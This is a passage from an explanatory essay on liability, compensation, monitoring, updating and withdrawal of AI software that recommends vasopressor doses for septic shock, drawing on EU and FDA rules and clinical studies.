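*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same researchers, in which all 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Writing down a dose before seeing the software's may therefore protect a doctor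 in court, as well as protecting her judgement.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird warns that radiologists now have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. A doctor who deferred to a vasopressor system for the same reason would give a patient in shock a dose she believed to be wrong. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, describe how legal protection can also distort choices, because doctors who are shielded when they use AI are more likely to rely on it, even when its advice is counterintuitive.

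Doctors may face growing pressure to defer to these systems. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that once an accurate tool becomes part of the standard of care, a doctor who ignores it could be negligent. No vasopressor system is near that point. For now, a hospital's written policy should state that it expects doctors to refuse unusual doses freely. A doctor who keeps the dose at 0.10 can then show a court that she followed her unit's rules.

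### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses several of the problems that Lawton and colleagues describe. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). A dosing system sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules.

The new rules treat software as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the family need not prove carelessness, but it must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the patient damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

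In the preamble, the European Union states that warnings cannot make a defective product safe and that people have especially high expectations of life-sustaining devices. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses in a user's concentration, which could include a tired doctor confirming a dose. If a product can develop unexpected behaviour, its manufacturer remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

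Other provisions move liability away from the doctor. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to a death, the developer still owes the family full compensation, although national law may let it recover some of the money from others. No contract can limit what the developer owes the family. A hospital that substantially changes a system without the developer's involvement can count as the manufacturer, so it should get legal advice before retraining one on its own patients' data. The exemption for researchers who publish free software non-commercially does not cover a company that builds a product from their code.

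A family with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If there is a defect and the death is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the death. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

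Suppose a software update stops the system from receiving blood-pressure readings, the system recommends a huge dose, and the patient dies of an abnormal heart rhythm. The family would have a strong claim against the developer, which could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, because it controls the updates.

A court might well find the system with 22 deaths against 20 defective, since patients can expect software not to make their care more dangerous. The system caused somewhere between 9% and 100% of the deaths, so neither side can prove whether it caused a particular patient's death, and whoever bears the burden of proof will lose. The presumption could therefore decide the case in the family's favour, unless the court finds that death in septic shock is too common to be typical of this defect.

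The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that they are "likely". The Directive does not define "likely". If judges take it to mean "more likely than not", the rule will not help a family that has only the trial results.

Developers are still not liable if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence. It should rarely help the developer of a sepsis system that copies the low doses given to dying patients, since an audit like Ren and Liao's can reveal that fault before the system is sold.

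The rules cover claims against manufacturers, but a family that sues the hospital for negligence still depends on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said the EU needed less regulation.

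### Who should pay

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the family must prove | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Usually the hospital, for its staff's fault | Carelessness, and that it caused the death | Careful records, but also doses chosen for their safety in court |
| Strict product liability | The developer | A defect, and that it caused the death | Better testing and design, but perhaps fewer products |
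| Pooled insurance | Developers, hospitals and clinicians, through premiums | Whatever the policy requires, but not which of them was at fault | Care if premiums follow results, and little if everyone pays the same |
| No-fault compensation | Taxpayers, or a levy | That the treatment caused the injury | Openness about mistakes, but little pressure on developers |

Negligence law works well for cases such as the unread overdose, where someone should have behaved differently. It works badly for the choice between 0.10 and 0.30, because a doctor can fear a lawsuit whichever she picks. Strict liability makes the company that can redesign the software pay, but only if the software is defective. If 18 patients in 100 die with the system and 20 without it, a court is unlikely to call it defective, even though it may have killed some of those 18.

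Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for insurance that pools risk between clinicians and developers. Its great advantage for a family is having only one place to claim. The members of the pool can dispute their shares afterwards.

No-fault schemes go further by compensating injured people without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand has had one since 1974 and bars most lawsuits in return. But patients there must still show that treatment caused the injury, so removing fault doesn't help families who have trouble proving causation, as nearly all families of patients with septic shock do.

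A fund could avoid that problem by charging the developer for its system's net harm. If full compensation for a death is $500,000, the developer of the system with 22 deaths per 100 patients instead of 20 would pay $1 million for the two extra deaths, and the 22 families would get about $45,000 each. The loss-of-chance formula would give them only $10,000 each, or $220,000 altogether, because survivors never claim for the chance they lost. With the fund, families also wouldn't have to prove that the system caused their relative's death, which they cannot do.

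The fund would pay some families too little and pay others for deaths that the system didn't cause. It would also need a fair comparison with usual care for as long as hospitals used the system, and it would pay nothing for the system with 18 deaths, against 20 under usual care. This would be hard on anyone whose relative died because of the software. But some patients die under usual care whom another dose would have saved, and nobody compensates their families either.

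For now, a hospital has to rely mostly on its contract. It should not buy a dosing system from a developer that refuses to contribute to damages, uses a clause to exclude claims by staff, or carries too little insurance to pay. The hospital should also promise its doctors in writing that it will defend them whether they follow the system's advice or refuse it, except when they ignore an obvious danger.

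Even if the daughter receives compensation, she will still need an explanation of what happened to her mother. Since 2014, English hospitals have had a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients or their families about serious safety incidents and to apologise. To give an honest account, the hospital needs a record of the data the software received, its recommendation, the version in use, the dose the doctor would have chosen on her own, and her reason for changing it. The hospital should keep these records for at least ten years, because a family can generally bring a claim under the European rules until ten years after the product went on sale. The person who meets the daughter should have the authority to change how the unit uses the system, and should later tell her what has changed.

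## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the system

A trial shows how a dosing system performed with particular patients, drugs and staff, all of which keep changing after a hospital adopts the system. The AI Clinician's training records, for example, date from 2001 to 2012. Since then doctors have changed how they define sepsis, which fluids they prefer and when they add vasopressin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that such changes can make sepsis software less accurate even if nobody alters it.

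The software's advice also depends on how a hospital records doses. Norepinephrine comes as a salt, and some hospitals record the weight of the salt while others record only the norepinephrine in it. An infusion recorded as 0.20 µg/kg/min of the salt contains about 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Suppose the developers used the weight of norepinephrine and the hospital uses the weight of the salt. The software would then read the current dose of the woman with the perforated bowel as double the actual dose. If her doctors followed its advice to give 0.30, the pump would deliver half of what the developers intended.

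### Moving to another hospital

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Sepsis Watch, software from the university hospital system Duke Health, would work in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. Sepsis Watch predicts who has or will develop sepsis, but does not choose treatment. The researchers ran it on the records of about 205,000 visits to four sites and measured how often it gave a higher risk to a patient with sepsis than to one without. On this measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.906 and 0.960, so it still distinguished the two groups well in the new hospital system.

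In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Both teams could check the predictions because a patient's record eventually shows whether she had sepsis, but a hospital can't check a dosing policy this way. In 2021, Luca Roggeveen and colleagues took a policy for fluids and vasopressors learned from the Boston records and evaluated it on an Amsterdam database. It scored better than the doctors in both places, although the patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between them. But the scores came from off-policy evaluation, which has the same weaknesses in both databases.

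Zhao also points out that a policy changes which conditions patients reach, so it can become less reliable after installation. If a unit starts giving a dose of 0.30 early, it will soon have many patients with high pressures on high doses, a combination that may hardly appear in the training records. The policies that depart most from custom, which are the ones worth buying, are most at risk of this. A hospital adopting the system should therefore repeat the silent trial with its own data, then watch the first months of real use more closely than the silent trial alone would suggest.

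### When everyone follows the advice

Before a hospital adopts the software, some doctors give more vasopressor than others, and their patients' records allow a rough comparison. Adoption removes much of that variety. Suppose a hospital treats 400 patients with septic shock a year, and for 100 of them the software recommends a much higher dose than its doctors would have chosen. If survival is about 70% on either dose, the uncertainty in a year's comparison depends on how many doctors go along with the advice:

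| Patients on the software's dose | Patients on the usual dose | Approximate 95% margin of error for the difference in survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±18 percentage points |
| 90 | 10 | ±30 percentage points |
| 98 | 2 | ±64 percentage points |

The last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because doctors will have had reasons for refusing the advice in those two cases. So the more the staff trust the software, the less they can learn from their records about whether that trust is justified.

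Comparing this year's survival with last year's is a poor way to monitor the system. With 400 patients a year and no real change, chance alone would produce a drop of three percentage points or more about one year in six. A milder flu season or a new surgeon could also hide a real drop.

Retraining a model on records made while the software was in use can introduce new errors. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with models that predict death and kidney injury in intensive care. When a good model warns doctors about a patient, they may save her, and her record then links the warning signs with survival. After one retraining on such records, the models lost 9% to 39% in specificity, so they raised more false alarms. A dosing policy has the same weakness, because its later training data would come largely from patients treated on its advice.

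### Ways to keep a comparison

The most reliable remedy is to keep assigning some patients at random to usual care. If one patient in ten got usual care, detecting a survival difference of three percentage points would take about 20,000 patients, including 2,000 in the comparison group. A hospital with 400 patients a year would need 50 years to enrol that many. Fifty such hospitals could do it in a year, but the developer or a regulator would have to organise them.

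Monitoring the software by keeping a comparison group who are treated without it is hard to justify once a good trial has shown that it saves three more lives in every hundred patients. In a comparison group of 2,000, about 60 patients would die who would have lived with the software. Nobody could claim equipoise, and few relatives would agree to a patient joining that group.

Randomisation remains defensible where there is real doubt about which option is better. When a new version comes out, hospitals can randomly assign patients to the old or new version. They can also keep randomising patients in groups for which the trial gave no clear answer, perhaps older patients whose blood pressure is already on target. These comparisons are narrower than comparing the software with no software, but they concern the decisions hospitals still have to make.

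Staggered introduction is a good way to evaluate the software when hospitals first adopt it. Twelve hospitals might switch to it in random order, two a month, so that the later ones serve as a comparison for the earlier ones over the same winter. This takes little extra effort, since few developers could install the system everywhere on one day anyway. But the comparison ends when the last hospital switches, and the software may start to fail two years later. Hospitals would have to stagger each major update too.

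Every hospital should record why doctors refuse the system's advice, which requires no randomisation. A short list of reasons would be enough: wrong data, a danger specific to this patient, the patient's wishes, a move to comfort care, or simple disagreement. The first four supply facts that old records usually lack. Cases of simple disagreement are the most useful for comparing doses because nothing recorded about the patient explains the choice, although the doctor may have noticed something she couldn't name. These records are best used to decide what to test next, and are a poor basis for concluding that the doctors or the software were right.

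### Systems that go on learning

So far the software has been locked between updates. An adaptive system keeps changing as it learns from the patients it treats, so it could follow changes in drugs and patients without waiting years for a new version. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, list the dangers. New data can teach a system false associations or cause what engineers call catastrophic forgetting, in which it overwrites something useful it had learned. Tampering with the data of a locked system spoils single recommendations, but in an adaptive system the damage can reach every later patient. Doctors might also choose what to enter in the hope of steering the software, much as people try to train a music service.

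An invented example shows why learning from each outcome is a form of trial and error. Among earlier patients in the woman's state, 15 of 20 (75%) survived on band 4 and 73 of 100 (73%) on band 3, so the software recommends band 4. If the next patient on band 4 dies, its survival rate drops to 15 of 21 (71%), and the software changes its recommendation to band 3 for everyone in that state, even though the death may have had nothing to do with the dose.

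The error can also last. If doctors now follow the advice and give only band 3, no new patients test band 4, and its estimate stays at 71% even if the true figure is 76%. The software can correct the estimate only if some patients get the dose it currently rates as worse, so an adaptive system may keep such errors unless it experiments on patients.

That supports the view that using an adaptive system is research and needs review by an ethics committee and consent from patients. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* notes that the learning phase has traditionally counted as research, and that patients may fear becoming research subjects during routine care. A patient who agrees to treatment normally expects her doctors to choose a dose for her sake, not for its value to the next patient.

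Supporters of continuous learning reply that hospitals have a duty to improve. Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued in 2013 that a health system should routinely learn from the care it gives, and that patients have some obligation to contribute because they benefit from what was learned from earlier patients. Rigid research rules can also do harm. Intensive care units in Michigan sharply cut bloodstream infections with a checklist of simple precautions such as hand-washing, but in 2007 the American research-protection office objected that the project lacked proper review and consent. It relented only after public protest.

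*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* cites adaptive drug trials, which researchers have run for more than 30 years, as a precedent. But those trials had protocols, oversight and consenting participants, so they show that adaptive learning can be ethical research, not that it stops being research. The Michigan checklist is also a weak precedent, because nobody doubted that washing hands was safe, whereas a new vasopressor dose can kill.

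The duty to improve justifies collecting outcomes from routine care and using them to prepare a better version offline, but not giving that version to patients before anyone has tested it. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls for stronger ethical oversight where an update might endanger patients before validation. In septic shock, the hospital should treat use of the software as a trial if the software may choose a dose partly to learn from the result, or may change its own rule while treating patients.

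### Different versions for different patients

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish changes in a system over time from differences between its copies at different sites. If each copy learns from its own hospital, two patients with identical readings at different hospitals can get different doses on the same day. Regulators would have to monitor every copy. If each copy had a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a year, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies would develop one that year.

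Whether the differences are unfair depends on the alternative. Suppose a shared version gives 73% survival at every hospital. Local learning raises survival to 75% in a large city hospital but lowers it to 71% in a small rural one, whose copy has too few patients to learn from. The rural patients have a legitimate complaint, because they would do better with the shared version. If their survival had stayed at 73%, returning the city hospital to the shared version would harm its patients without helping the rural ones.

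Developers can prevent local differences with federated learning, in which hospitals train one shared system without sending their records elsewhere. This needs computing equipment and common data formats that poorer hospitals may lack. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that it can also favour the majority, because a rule that works best on average may suit a minority badly. An error in the shared system also reaches every hospital at once. A reasonable compromise is to use a shared, locked version by default, and local versions only where a test has shown that they do better. The version should not change during a patient's stay, so that the one her family agreed to is the one that sets her dose.

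### How the FDA handles updates

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts:

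- A description of the planned changes, including how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan will probably need a new application. A change must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was little data at first, and must keep the variability of the settings within a stated range.

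Hatherley wrote in 2024 that the FDA approved only locked systems. In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. International regulators have since adopted similar principles. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the IMDRF asks for a mechanism that blocks any change that fails its test, and for monitoring of the changes' cumulative effect.

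Small losses can add up across updates. If each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the previous version, three updates can each pass this test and together erase a three-point gain in survival. In the FDA's example of a patient-monitoring alarm, the manufacturer therefore has to compare the retrained version with the original device.

For vasopressor doses, testing an update is the harder problem. The FDA's questions about a "reference standard" make sense for an alarm or a scan, where someone can establish the true answer, but not for a dose. Ruling out a one-percentage-point loss in survival would take a trial with about 31,000 patients on each version, and scoring the update on old records would have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

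A change control plan works well for letting a dosing system accept readings from a new monitor or for tightening its dose cap, but badly for a retrained policy that gives different doses. Such updates should be rare, large enough to be worth testing, and subject to a new trial. The FDA is still working out its approach to newer systems. In August 2026 it asked for comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), a category that could include a language model that proposes sepsis treatments.

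### What the hospital should track

| What to track | What it can reveal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended and delivered doses | Changed units, a faulty update, sicker patients | Check the data the same day if typical doses shift suddenly |
| Survival, organ failure and later disability, by patient group | Harm that the average hides | Pool results with other hospitals and have a statistician review them |
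| Overrides and their reasons | Bad advice, missing facts, or doctors who no longer check | Investigate a fall as well as a rise |
| Near misses | Faults that someone caught in time | Correct the cause and warn other users |
| Late or missing data | Advice based on old readings | Hide the recommendation until the data return |

Near misses deserve more attention than their frequency alone would justify. When a nurse catches a mistyped weight, the hospital can see the fault and its cause at once. Survival figures take longer to collect and are noisier. A hospital that uses the system for 60 older patients a year can estimate their survival rate only to within about 12 percentage points either way.

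When doctors override the software less often, the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking its advice. To find out which, the hospital can ask a second doctor, who hasn't seen the advice, to choose doses for a sample of recent cases. If she disagrees with the software as often as doctors did in the first month, the doctors reviewing its advice have probably become less careful.

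### Switching it off and doing without it

Any doctor or nurse should be able to stop using the software for one patient, and the senior doctor on duty should be able to suspend it for the whole unit at once, without asking the developer. It should restart only after someone has found the cause of the problem and the medical director has approved the restart in writing. Nobody whose bonus or research depends on the system should take part in that decision.

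Suspending the system can also harm patients. If a trial has shown that the system saves three more lives per hundred patients, a hospital that treats 400 such patients a year loses about one life for every month the system is needlessly suspended. A suspension should therefore have a deadline for review, perhaps two weeks. If the fault came with an update, going back to the previous version may be better than switching the system off, and the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for doing so. Going back won't help if the cause lies in the hospital's data, or if the old version can't handle a drug or monitor that the unit has since adopted.

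The hospital should permanently withdraw the system if later evidence shows there is no longer a reason to have it, if a fault keeps returning, or if the developer no longer maintains it. The contract should give the hospital its records in a usable form and require the developer to tell every user when another hospital withdraws the system.

None of this works unless staff can still dose without the software. They may have to do so without notice, since ransomware attacks have already shut down operating theatres, as Hatherley notes. New doctors should learn vasopressor dosing before they use the system, and the unit should practise for sudden outages, including at night.

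Simulation alone is probably not enough to maintain doctors' skills, since there are signs that they may lose skill while they rely on software. Until a trial has shown that the system benefits patients, the unit can switch it off for randomly chosen weeks, which keeps doctors in practice and provides a comparison group. Once a trial has shown a benefit, switching it off would deprive patients of a treatment that works. Doctors can instead write down their own dose before they see the recommendation, at least for a regular sample of patients, and discuss large differences with a colleague. Patients then keep any benefit the software gives, while doctors continue to make the decision themselves.
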